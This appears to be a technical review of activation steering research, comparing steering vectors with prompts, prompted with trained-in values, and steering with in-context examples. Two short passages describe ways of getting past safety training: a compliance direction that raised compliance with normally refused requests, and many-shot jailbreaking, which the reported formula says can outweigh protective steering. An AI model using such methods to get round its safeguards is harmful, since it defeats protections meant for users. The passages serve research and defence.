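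Adding the same vector to every story's representation leaves the distances between them unchanged, which explains some of this. For example, stories at (1, 1) and (4, 5) are 5 apart, and they stay 5 apart whatever vector is added to both. A question about emotion tends to bring stories with the same emotion together and move others away. Adding a vector can't do that at the layer where it is added, though it can still change distances in later layers, because those are nonlinear. The experiments also concern what a model should report about an input, such as its topic or emotion. A request for a tone or a value may require less rearrangement, because the change needed is often much the same for every input.

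### Prompts and trait directions

If a prompt and a steering vector for the same trait have something in common, the prompt should move activations along the vector. *Neural Transparency* (2025) turns this into a score for system prompts. It takes the activation a of the system prompt's last token and projects it onto the persona vector b for a trait:

s = a·b / |b|

With the vector (3, 0) from the earlier example, an activation of (2, 2) scores 2. A positive score predicts that the chatbot will show the trait, and a negative one predicts the opposite. The calculation needs only the system prompt, so a chatbot's designer could see the score before the chatbot answers anything.

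To test the score, the researchers generated five system prompts for each of five levels of a trait, then fitted a line at every layer relating the requested level to the score. This checks whether the activation reflects the prompt's instruction. It's weaker evidence about what the chatbot will write, because a model can represent an instruction without following it. The scale of the scores also varied widely between traits, so a score of 2 on two different traits doesn't predict equally strong behavior.

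Zhu and Zhu calculated the change to one token's activation that would best reproduce a safety prompt's effect on attention in OLMo 3 7B, an open model. At the layers they examined, this change had a positive cosine similarity with an ordinary difference-in-means vector for safety. They describe this as partial alignment.

### Replacing a prompt token with a change to another token

The calculation behind that comparison comes from a theorem by Zhu and Zhu. Suppose someone appends one prompt token, p, to an input whose last token is t. Under certain conditions, one could instead leave out p and change the activation of t so that a later token receives exactly the same information through attention. Zhu and Zhu cite related work by Kang and colleagues, *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026), whose interventions follow a prompt's contributions through attention.

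An attention head's output for the current token is a weighted average of values:

o = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the current token's query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the number of entries in the query. When p is present, t and p together add aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ to the top of the fraction and aₜ + aₚ to the bottom. Without p, the steered t can supply both amounts by itself if

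- its weight rises to aₜ + aₚ
- its value becomes (aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

Suppose t has weight 1 and value 2, the prompt token p has weight 3 and value 6, and the rest of the text has total weight 4 and average value 1. The output is then (1×2 + 3×6 + 4×1)/8 = 3. Without p, t would need weight 4 and value 20/4 = 5 to give the same output, (4×5 + 4×1)/8 = 3.

A single change r to the activation of t has to achieve both. Zhu and Zhu construct it as

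r = s(hₚ − hₜ) + cz, with s = aₚ / (aₜ + aₚ)

The first part moves the activation of t toward that of p, three quarters of the way in the example, which gives t the right value. But it also changes the key, usually by the wrong amount to give the right weight. The vector z corrects this. Moving along z doesn't change the head's value but does change how well the key matches the query, and c sets how far to move. The theorem requires such a direction to exist. Since a head compresses each activation into a much shorter value vector, many directions usually have no effect on it.

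A similar calculation gives the strength needed to steer one token in place of several. If the attention weights barely change, adding a vector at strength λ to a group of tokens has the same effect on the output as adding it to one token j at strength λ × (total weight of the group)/aⱼ, where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j. If two tokens receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first takes four times the strength of steering both. Zhu and Zhu tested this on OLMo 3 7B by replacing steering at 128 positions with steering at one. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted one gave the lowest average error. They also tested prefix steering, which acts only on the last prompt token or on a few tokens starting there, and found that it often keeps much of the behavioral effect with less loss of capability.

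### Why the match is harder to keep with more tokens

Zhu and Zhu calculate r for one query, but each new token in a reply has its own query, and r may not produce a match for it. The steered token replaces t and p correctly only while their relative weights stay right, and those weights depend on how the query lines up with certain directions among the keys. Changes to the query that are perpendicular to these directions don't break the match.

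With one prompt token and one steered token, there are at most two such directions. If a query has 128 entries, it can still vary in at least 126 dimensions. Each further prompt or steered token can add another direction. Replacing a 20-token instruction with steering at one token could use up 21 dimensions and leave 107. Steering another 100 generated tokens could leave as few as 7, and a new query would then be much more likely to break the match. Applying the vector at more positions can therefore make the match more fragile, even though one might expect it to make steering more like a persistent instruction.

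When a query leaves the matching set, the error grows at most in proportion to how far it has moved. Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, whose attention includes normalization and position information that the theorem leaves out. They fitted a vector to match the effect of four prompt tokens, then changed the query by varying amounts. The error was very small when the query stayed in the matching set and grew as the query moved away. The error also tended to grow when Zhu and Zhu lengthened the prompt or steered more tokens.

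The theorem covers one attention head at one layer, with the query and the rest of the context held fixed. In a real model, steering at one layer changes the queries and context in later layers, where the theorem no longer applies. Each layer also has many heads, and they all receive the same r. Zhu and Zhu construct an example with two heads that can each be matched separately, but not with the same r. A match may still be possible, because the model adds the heads' outputs together and their errors can cancel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

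The gap between prompting and steering widens over a whole reply. Practical steering uses one vector for many inputs, while r depends on the prompt, the context and the query. Once the two methods produce different words, the later contexts differ too. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that the methods are equivalent during free generation.

### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* addresses the reverse question, whether a prompt could produce the same activations as steering, and proves that almost surely no prompt does so exactly. A model accepts only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The proof shows that a steered activation has probability zero of landing exactly on one of these points, taken over the model's random starting weights, and that training doesn't change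 this. The result holds for steering vectors computed as differences in means as well as for random vectors. Even a vector chosen to match a prompt's activation at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

This is consistent with Zhu and Zhu, who match the output of attention at a later token. The activation of the steered token itself can still be one that no text would produce. The theorem also rules out only exact equality, so a prompt could come extremely close to a steered activation. The researchers leave how close for future work.

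Their experiments suggest that ordinary steering doesn't come very close, at least in models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. They used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. In Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, it recovered the original prompts from normal activations but failed at the first token on every steered prompt. When the researchers took the nearest token anyway, they usually got the original prompt back. The steered activation was closer to the text the model had read than to any text asking for the new behavior.

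They also put up to 64 few-shot examples before a request that Llama 3.2 1B would normally refuse. With 32 or more examples, the model refused less often, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Distance is a crude measure here because dozens of examples change activations in many ways unrelated to refusal. Still, the result provides no evidence that the examples worked by reproducing the vector's effect on the activations.

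### Small changes in many places, or a large one in a single place

Steering can change a model's internal state much as changing the text would. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the state after each one. They then altered the activation at one written state without changing the written token. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit had altered the state rather than simply forcing a particular answer.

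A more conventional steering vector worked nearly as well on the first version, producing the intended next state in 64.3% of new examples. But only 5.7 to 13.4% of its squared length lay in the directions of the successful edit, so it got similar answers mostly by changing the model's activations in other directions.

Shih and colleagues then compared the size of such vectors with the changes that prompts make. A Qwen model converted verbs from present to past tense, and a Llama model translated English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. A shuffled version paired the questions with the wrong answers, so "dog" might be followed by "gato". The researchers built a vector from the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts and used it to restore the right behavior on shuffled ones.

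At the steering layer, the last-token activations for the correct and shuffled prompts differed by a vector with a median length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The working vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, at 210.80 and 20.22. The table shows the average improvement from several changes to the shuffled run. A score of 1 is the improvement from replacing the last token's activation with the correct prompt's at the steering layer and every later layer.

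| Change at the steering layer only | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation with the correct prompt's | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the vector, scaled to the prompt's natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

Shih and colleagues inserted the correct prompt's activation at a single layer while the model processed a prompt with shuffled examples, and it had almost no effect. In later layers, the last token still attends to the shuffled examples, which probably cancels out such a small change. A real prompt keeps contributing across layers, so a vector added only once has to be large to match its effect.

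This won't be true at every layer or for every task. Cheng and Kriegeskorte changed answers by replacing one layer's activation with an estimate of the activation another prompt would produce. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model, at layers 7 and 8, and chose settings in which steering worked well. Their two prompts also differed only in how they paired the examples, and adding a whole instruction might change the activation more.

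Even with vectors this large, direction mattered in Llama, where the right vector scored 0.824 and others of the same length scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the vector made for the task scored 0.544, while three other vectors, including one built for a different task, scored slightly higher, between 0.612 and 0.665. A random direction scored only 0.175. A successful result in Qwen would therefore be poor evidence that the vector represents the task, unless the researcher also tried other vectors of the same length.

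## How prompted values differ internally from values learned in training

A model may stress tradition because of its training or because a system prompt instructs it to. Han and colleagues built a separate value vector for each case and found that the two partly overlap. The vector from prompted responses also contains a component that is nearly the same for every value, which they interpret as general compliance with instructions. They steered the model with both vectors, so the study compares two internal mechanisms and doesn't test whether prompting works better than steering.

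### Two vectors for every value

Han and colleagues start from 26,334 opening messages that people sent to real chatbots, all relevant to Schwartz's ten values. Their main model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, answers each message with an empty system prompt, which shows what they call intrinsic values. It also answers with a system prompt that sets a value, such as "You value Stimulation" followed by a definition of stimulation as excitement, novelty and challenge. They choose the prompt for each message at random from 500 versions, made from five templates with 100 wordings of the definition each.

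GPT-4o mini then sorts the responses by whether they express the value. For example, advising a user who asks how to earn more to lead projects and seek promotion counts as expressing achievement, but telling another user to stop tying self-worth to productivity does not. GPT-4o mini agreed with human annotators on 91.5% of a 300-item sample.

Han and colleagues use the sorted responses to compute one difference-in-means vector per value for each condition, averaging over all the tokens of a response. Using all the tokens worked better than using only the first, middle or last five, and in Llama 3.1 8B the intrinsic vector from the first five tokens slightly lowered the target value. The prompted vector is the difference between prompted responses that expressed the value and prompted responses that didn't. Heyman and Vandeputte instead measured the difference between running a model with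 a prompt and without one.

The two achievement examples answer different questions, so the vector can encode their topics, as happened with Xenos and colleagues' skewed example sets. The intrinsic vector is probably more susceptible to this because, without a prompt, whether a response mentions success depends largely on what the user asked.

### Removing what the two vectors share

At layer 14 of Qwen 2.5 7B, the intrinsic and prompted vectors for the same value have positive cosine similarity. To find out what each can do without the other, Han and colleagues remove from each vector its projection on the other. Writing i for the intrinsic vector and p for the prompted one, the two remainders are

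i − (i·p / p·p) p  and  p − (i·p / i·i) i

Suppose i = (2, 0) and p = (3, 3). Then i·p is 6, p·p is 18 and i·i is 4. Subtracting a third of p from i leaves (1, −1), which is perpendicular to p. Subtracting one and a half times i from p leaves (0, 3), which is perpendicular to i.

If the first number stands for the value and the second for something that only prompting adds, the prompted remainder is exactly that addition. The intrinsic remainder is harder to interpret because it keeps half of the value but also points against the addition, even though i had no component in that direction. A weak result for an intrinsic remainder could therefore come partly from steering against whatever prompting adds.

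The table shows how much value scores changed when Han and colleagues steered with all four vectors. The questionnaire is Schwartz's, which has fixed answer options. In the free-form version, the model writes its own answer and GPT-4o scores it from 0 to 10. Each figure is an average over ten values and five languages. The steering strength was 4 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 2 for the other models.

| Vector | Qwen 2.5 7B, questionnaire | Qwen 2.5 7B, free-form | Llama 3.1 8B, questionnaire | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, questionnaire |
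|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 | +1.10 | −0.25 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 | +1.40 | −0.18 |
| Intrinsic remainder | +0.47 | +0.48 | +0.37 | −0.43 |
| Prompted remainder | +1.62 | +0.52 | +1.05 | −0.22 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector in Qwen 2.5 7B keeps 73% of its effect after the subtraction, while the intrinsic vector keeps 27%. Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar gap. Han and colleagues conclude that prompted vectors contain extra information that helps them steer. But in the free-form answers, both vectors keep about half of their effect, and the full vectors have nearly equal effects. The asymmetry may therefore be largely specific to choosing among fixed answers. The steering formula multiplies both vectors by the same strength without first scaling them to the same length, so a longer vector would change the activations more.

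All the vectors come from English responses, but they also work in other languages. The prompted vector raised Qwen 2.5 7B's questionnaire scores by 2.44 in English, 1.49 in Chinese and 2.71 in Spanish. The remainders differed most in Korean, where the prompted one raised scores by 1.96 and the intrinsic one lowered them by 0.58. The effect did not transfer across languages in the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its full vectors raised scores in English by 0.80 (intrinsic) and 0.65 (prompted), but both lowered them by about 1.6 in Korean.

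Steering raised a value's score less when the model already scored high on that value. Across several models, the correlation between the unsteered score and the gain was −0.66 for intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones. A small gain on benevolence may only mean that the model already scored near the top of the scale.

The vectors also changed behavior outside questionnaires, in the text-based games of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The prompted power vector raised Qwen 2.5 7B's power-seeking score by 11.3%, and the intrinsic power vector raised it by 6.6%. Both benevolence vectors lowered the score by about 3%.

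### Neurons behind the vectors

Han and colleagues next look for the parts of the model that produce these directions. The MLP in each layer consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum:

MLP(h) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Here aⱼ is how strongly neuron j activates on the current token, and wⱼ is the fixed direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream. If wⱼ lies partly along a value vector, the neuron contributes to that vector whenever it activates.

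The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value span a plane. Han and colleagues project each neuron's vector wⱼ onto this plane and keep the 15% of neurons with the longest projections as value neurons. They then use singular value decomposition to find the axis in the plane along which the two vectors together are strongest. If the two vectors were (2, 0) and (3, 3), this shared axis would be about (0.78, 0.63). A second axis runs perpendicular to it, with the intrinsic vector toward one end and the prompted vector toward the other. A neuron counts as shared, intrinsic-unique or prompted-unique if its projection lies within 30° of the corresponding direction. In the example, a neuron with a projection of (4, 3) would count as shared because its projection is about 2° from the shared axis.

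Han and colleagues found more shared neurons than prompted-unique or intrinsic-unique neurons at every cutoff they tried. They then multiplied each group's activations by 7 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Averaged over the five languages, this raised questionnaire scores by 1.44 for shared neurons, 0.86 for prompted-unique neurons and 0.39 for intrinsic-unique neurons.

This steering test is better evidence than the count, because selecting the top 15% would produce "value neurons" in any model. A language model also described what activates the neurons. Some of the shared neurons fit their values well, such as security neurons that respond to institutional risk and universalism neurons that respond to collective welfare. But only 5 to 9% of the selected neurons, depending on the cutoff, had a recognizable connection to values. Most of the others may just have output directions that happen to align with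 a value.

### Variety of wording

Steering with intrinsic vectors gives somewhat more varied text. Han and colleagues measured this on written answers to dilemmas in English. The table's first measure is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, and the second adjusts that share for text length.

| Vector (Qwen 2.5 7B) | Distinct word pairs | Adjusted for length | Frequent words when steering toward achievement |
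|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0.362 | 0.298 | work, project, high |
| Prompted | 0.342 | 0.298 | achievement, growth, goals |
| Intrinsic remainder | 0.402 | 0.345 | provide, consider, term |
| Prompted remainder | 0.203 | 0.182 | achieve, excellence, goal |

The full vectors differ little in the variety of output they produce, and not at all on the adjusted measure. The remainders differ a great deal, but the intrinsic remainder raised English questionnaire scores by only 0.23, so much of the variety in its output may be what the model would produce with almost no steering.

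Prompting narrows the model's wording even without steering. When Qwen 2.5 7B answered dilemmas with a value-setting prompt, 41.8% of its word pairs were distinct, compared with 43.9% without the prompt, and the answers were about equally long. The prompted vector probably inherits this effect.

One possible cause is that the prompts name the value, which leads the model to repeat it. Han and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that describe behavior instead, such as seeking out difficult tasks and setting demanding goals, and built new vectors from the responses. In this comparison, the length-adjusted score was 0.322 for the original prompted vectors, 0.400 for the new ones and 0.422 for the intrinsic ones. The new vectors closed more than three quarters of the gap between the original prompted vectors and the intrinsic ones, though Han and colleagues call the recovery slight.

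Their other test supports their claim better. They multiplied each vector by the matrix that turns a final activation into vocabulary scores, to see which tokens the vector directly promotes. The prompted vector for achievement promotes "success", "excellence" and "goals", while the intrinsic one promotes more general words like "development", "strategic" and "project". On a measure of how widely a vector spreads its effect over the vocabulary, intrinsic vectors averaged 0.313 and the original prompted vectors 0.141. The vectors from behavioral descriptions scored only 0.159.

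The narrow focus extends beyond English. About a fifth of the tokens that the prompted remainders promote most are in other languages, and some of these are translations of the value's name. This may help explain why those remainders still work in Korean.

The neuron descriptions are consistent with this. Intrinsic-unique neurons for achievement respond to personal projects, effort and setbacks, even in text that never mentions achievement. Prompted-unique neurons more often respond to obvious keywords, such as "warning" and "threat" for security. However, the two groups lie at opposite ends of a single axis, so the method can't show whether training adds something that promotes variety or prompting adds something that suppresses it.

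### What prompting adds to every value

For each of the ten values, Han and colleagues subtract the intrinsic vector from the prompted one:

d = p − i

In the two-number example, d is (3, 3) − (2, 0) = (1, 3). The ten differences point in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476 between pairs, and their mean direction accounts for 48 to 68% of the variation among them. If prompting only strengthened whichever value the prompt named, the differences would point in ten different directions, with those for opposing values far apart.

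Han and colleagues propose that this common direction represents compliance with the system prompt. To test this, they steered models along it on tasks unrelated to values. Steering improved translation when the model had to mark gender in a particular way, which it could already do, but gave almost no improvement on strict formatting in JSON, a machine-readable data format. They conclude that the direction makes a model use abilities it already has and doesn't create new ones. Steering also made models more likely to comply with requests that their safety training would normally make them refuse.

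Another possible explanation for the formatting result is that a single direction is too simple to produce JSON, which requires a bracket at one token and a comma at another. The vector could then fail even if the model were capable of the task. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a single direction was too simple for other formatting instructions.

The common direction may also include a tendency to mention values explicitly. The word "values" was among the frequent output words for six of the ten values with prompted vectors, but for none with intrinsic vectors. This tendency wouldn't explain the improvement in translation, so compliance still better explains at least part of the direction.

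Vectors from the *Persona Vectors* pipeline seem to contain some of the same component, which makes sense because they also come from prompted responses. The persona vector for altruism has a cosine similarity of 0.42 with prompted benevolence and 0.31 with intrinsic benevolence. Its similarity is 0.23 with prompted power and 0.03 with intrinsic power. Altruism and power have little in common as values, but the altruism vector and the prompted power vector both come from a model following a prompt. When a vector built this way changes a model's behavior, part of the effect may come from the model becoming more compliant in general.

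### Schwartz's circle in activation space

If prompting adds compliance, the values themselves should lie in the part that the intrinsic and prompted vectors share. Han and colleagues tested this with the ten shared axes from Qwen 2.5 7B. They projected the axes onto the two dimensions that capture most of their variation and compared the layout with Schwartz's circle. The axes grouped into his four broad families of values, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 (1 would be a perfect fit). The match for the ten individual values was looser but better than chance. The axes that separate intrinsic from prompted vectors did not form a circle.

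*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., September 2026) ran a larger test with 20 values: Schwartz's nineteen plus objectivity. The researchers assembled about 26,000 questions, each with a neutral answer and one that expresses a value, and built vectors with seven steering methods. Twenty values spaced evenly around a circle are 18° apart, so the theory predicts a cosine similarity of cos 18° ≈ 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one to remove anything common to every value. They then computed the similarity of all 190 pairs and correlated the results with the predictions.

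| Method | Fit to circle, Qwen 3.5 9B Base | Accuracy gain (points) | Fit to circle, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
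| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

The fit is a rank correlation, and the gain is how much more often the model picks the answer that expresses the value. The first four methods start from differences between activations, and only their fits to the circle are statistically significant. The last three derive the vector from its effect on the model's output. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that these three find shortcuts, directions that produce the right answer without representing the value.

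In Qwen, most methods steer about equally well, so a vector that steers well may not represent the value in Schwartz's sense. In Llama, three of the four methods based on activation differences also steer much better. Even the best fit, 0.51, leaves most of the arrangement unexplained.

Many of the questions come from arguments that annotators had labeled with several values. If neighboring values share examples, their vectors will look alike for that reason alone. When the researchers favored examples with a single label, the correlations fell, but the gap between the two kinds of method remained. The gap also remained when they paraphrased every question and answer.

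For differences in means, the fit improved with model size, from 0.25 in Qwen 3.5 0.8B to 0.46 in the 9B model. It fell to 0.24 in the instruction-tuned 9B model. Han and colleagues' main experiments all use instruction-tuned models, so their shared axes may show a weaker form of the circle than axes from base models would.

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered toward each value and measured the effect on the other nineteen. Some vectors have strong effects across all values, and some values are easy to raise, so they subtracted both tendencies before looking for a pattern. With the methods that fit the circle, compatible values tended to end up higher than those two tendencies would predict, and opposing values lower. The other methods showed almost no such pattern.

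## How in-context examples and steering strength combine

An operator can use few-shot examples and a steering vector at the same time. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that uses the number of examples and the steering strength to predict how likely a model is to show a behavior. In this account, examples in the prompt are evidence for a concept, such as a persona. Steering shifts the model's prior belief in that concept, meaning its belief before it reads any examples.

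### Examples as evidence

Suppose a prompt contains earlier exchanges in which the assistant agreed with statements typical of a psychopath. Let c be the hypothesis that the assistant has this persona and c′ the hypothesis that it doesn't. Bayes' rule combines a prior belief with evidence by multiplying odds:

odds after the examples = prior odds × (probability of the examples under c / probability under c′)

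If the prior odds are 1 to 50 and the examples are 100 times as likely under c, the posterior odds are 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the prior and the evidence become separate terms. "Belief" here means only the probability that shows in the model's answers.

Bigelow and colleagues assume that each example that contradicts a hypothesis lowers its log-probability by the same amount. In their experiments all N examples fit the persona, so c loses nothing and c′ loses an amount proportional to N. The evidence should then grow in a straight line. Real models learn less from each additional example, however, so the researchers let the nth example contribute only A/n^α. Adding up N of these contributions gives approximately

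A + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ γN^(1−α), with γ = A/(1−α)

With α = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. The discount comes from earlier measurements of language models, not from Bayes' rule.

The same reasoning applies to prompts that mix matching and contradicting examples. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, 16 matching examples contribute 4. If four of the 16 contradict the persona instead, the total falls to (12 − 4)/√16 = 2. Bigelow and colleagues used no mixed prompts with their personas, so they didn't test this.

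### Steering as a shift in the prior

The steering term relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose an activation contains an amount β of the persona's direction d, and a linear classifier can detect the persona from the activation. The log-odds of the persona are then aβ plus a constant. Steering with strength m adds m to β, which raises the log-odds by am. The increase is the same for every prompt, which is why Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change in the prior. In theory, a is the squared length of d, but a difference in means only approximates d, so they fit a to the data.

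Together, the terms give

log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

- m is the steering strength, and a is how much one unit of strength adds to the log-odds.
- b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. It is negative for behavior the model rarely shows.
- N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much they count.
- α sets how quickly further examples lose value. It has nothing to do with steering strength here.

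The standard sigmoid function converts log-odds L into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Log-odds of 0 give a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 give 88%, and log-odds of −2 give 12%.

### Crossing the threshold

With the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are m − 4 + √N. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

| Examples | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
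|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 16 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 25 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
| 64 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The crossover point N* is the number of examples at which the log-odds reach 0, beyond which the behavior is more likely than not:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

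In this case N* is (4 − m)². The crossover comes at 16 examples without steering, 9 at strength 1, 4 at strength 2 and 25 at strength −1. The first unit of strength replaces seven examples and the second replaces five, so the number of examples that a unit of steering replaces depends on the strength already applied.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest using the formula to predict many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving. Steering against the behavior raises the number of examples an attacker needs from 16 to 25 at strength −1 and to 36 at strength −2. However, the evidence term keeps growing as examples are added, so according to the formula a long enough prompt can overcome steering of any fixed strength.

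Small changes matter most near the crossover. Raising the strength from 0 to 1 adds 3 percentage points to the behavior's probability with no examples, 23 points with 16 examples and 1 point with 64. An application that always uses the model's more probable answer switches even more sharply. With nine examples, raising the strength from 0.9 to 1.1 changes its answer from no to yes, though the behavior's probability rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

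### Five personas and up to 128 examples

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using five sets of 1,000 questions. Each set represents a different persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, or the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks, "Is the following statement something you would say?" "Yes" matches the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half. They chose personas that models rarely show by default but adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so they had good reason to expect a full S-shaped curve.

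They built a difference-in-means vector for each persona and added it at layer 12, where an initial search had found the largest effect. They tested 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, at each of 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each persona, using 725 of these averages. These cover 29 of the strengths, apparently those from −3 to 3.

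To test the predictions, they left out up to three neighboring strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. These points are a harder test because many of the averaged probabilities are close to 100%, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit. Every number of examples remained in the fitting data, so the test shows that the formula can predict the effect of a new strength, but not that a curve fitted on short prompts would predict results for long ones.

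The formula also worked on other models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall correlation was 0.98 and the crossover correlation was 0.91. On Gemma 2 9B, both were 0.97. On Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples, the overall correlation was 0.98. The correlation was lowest, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science. Part of that drop may be because the probabilities start high and have less room to vary.

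Another task had three possible answers. The prompt's examples attached the wrong sentiment labels to sentences from financial news, and the model had to learn the new labeling. The correlation was 0.96. But this was still a choice between two concepts, because the vector pointed from the normal labels to the altered ones and the researchers scored only the probability of the altered label.

Narcissism responded less than the other personas to both examples and small amounts of steering, and its crossover came later. The formula can represent this with smaller values of a and γ, but it doesn't explain why both are smaller. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model has a weaker signal for narcissism, which would affect both methods.

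### When the strength is too high

The S-shaped response to steering held between strengths of −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two personas. At much higher strengths, the probability of the persona's answer fell back toward 50%, even with very long prompts.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues help explain this by proving that when every token of a transformer's input is steered, the output stops depending on the prompt as the strength grows. This happens because the model rescales the final activation to a standard size before choosing a token. For example, adding the vector (3, 0) at strength 100 turns the activations (2, 2) and (−5, 4) into (302, 2) and (295, 4). Rescaled to length one, both are almost exactly (1, 0), so the difference between them nearly disappears.

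A model in this state gives the same mixture of "yes" and "no" to every question. Each answer matches the persona on half of the statements, so the model matches it 50% of the time on average, whatever the mixture is. Adding more examples wouldn't help, because the output no longer depends on them.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also provide independent evidence for the S-shaped curve in generated text. At each steering strength, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the target concept was present. Across eleven models, the results mostly followed an S-shape. In some of the exceptions, punctuation became the most probable next token and the text degenerated. Their theorem also predicts an S-shape, but it doesn't require the log-odds to rise linearly, so it supports the general pattern more than the exact term *am*.

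Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering in some models, including Phi-4 mini. Setting a to 0 would fit these results but not explain them. The vector may have been poor, or the model may represent the concept nonlinearly or not at all. They used only difference-in-means vectors, so they can't tell these possibilities apart. They also can't explain why, in Llama 3.1 8B, vectors built from prompts with many examples had a weaker effect than vectors of the same length built from a single question.

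The formula also describes averages better than single cases. Two sets of 16 examples may move the model by different amounts, even though N is 16 for both. An operator could use the formula to estimate how often a behavior will appear across many prompts, but would have less reason to trust its prediction for a single prompt.

### Beliefs with more than two options

A persona question has two answers, so one number is enough to describe the model's belief. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a belief that takes two numbers to describe, the mean and spread of a normal distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a series of numbers drawn from the distribution, and after about 100 of them, the model's predictions closely matched it.

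The activations for different means lay along a curve. To steer toward a mean of 500, the researchers added half the difference between the average activations for means of 300 and 700. When the steered predictions reached 500, their spread was much too large, because a straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on a circle of radius 1, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), lies inside it. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to its original value.

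Emotions are linked in a similar way. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read short stories and rated each emotion from 0 to 10 after every sentence. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The closer two emotions were in the model's ratings, the more steering toward one tended to raise the other (correlation 0.65). A fuller formula would therefore need a steering term for every related concept as well as the target.

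The stories also show a problem with using N to measure evidence. Persona examples are similar enough to count, but one sentence in a story may change the mood completely while the next five change nothing. System prompts have the same problem, since a single instruction can outweigh many examples. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) instead assigns each prompt its own amount of evidence. It assumes that the effects of a prompt and a vector on a response's log-probability are approximately additive, provided that both change the output predictably. This assumption builds on the persona results but doesn't test them further.

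### How long a steered belief lasts

Bigelow and colleagues measure a model's current answer, which doesn't show how firmly it holds the belief. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty both expect heads half the time, but the next toss should change the first person's estimate much more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how firmly models hold a belief by setting it and then giving them new evidence.

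In one experiment, a difference-in-means vector pointed from records of coin tosses with 25% heads to records with 75% heads. Adding it could make a model give the same prediction as a real record would. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, 16 new tosses then undid the effect, but a neutral passage of the same length about a town library did not. An ideal observer who had seen a real record of 64 tosses would still base about four fifths of their estimate on it after 16 new ones. In Qwen3.8 27B, which replaces ordinary attention in three of every four layers, the vector's effect persisted.

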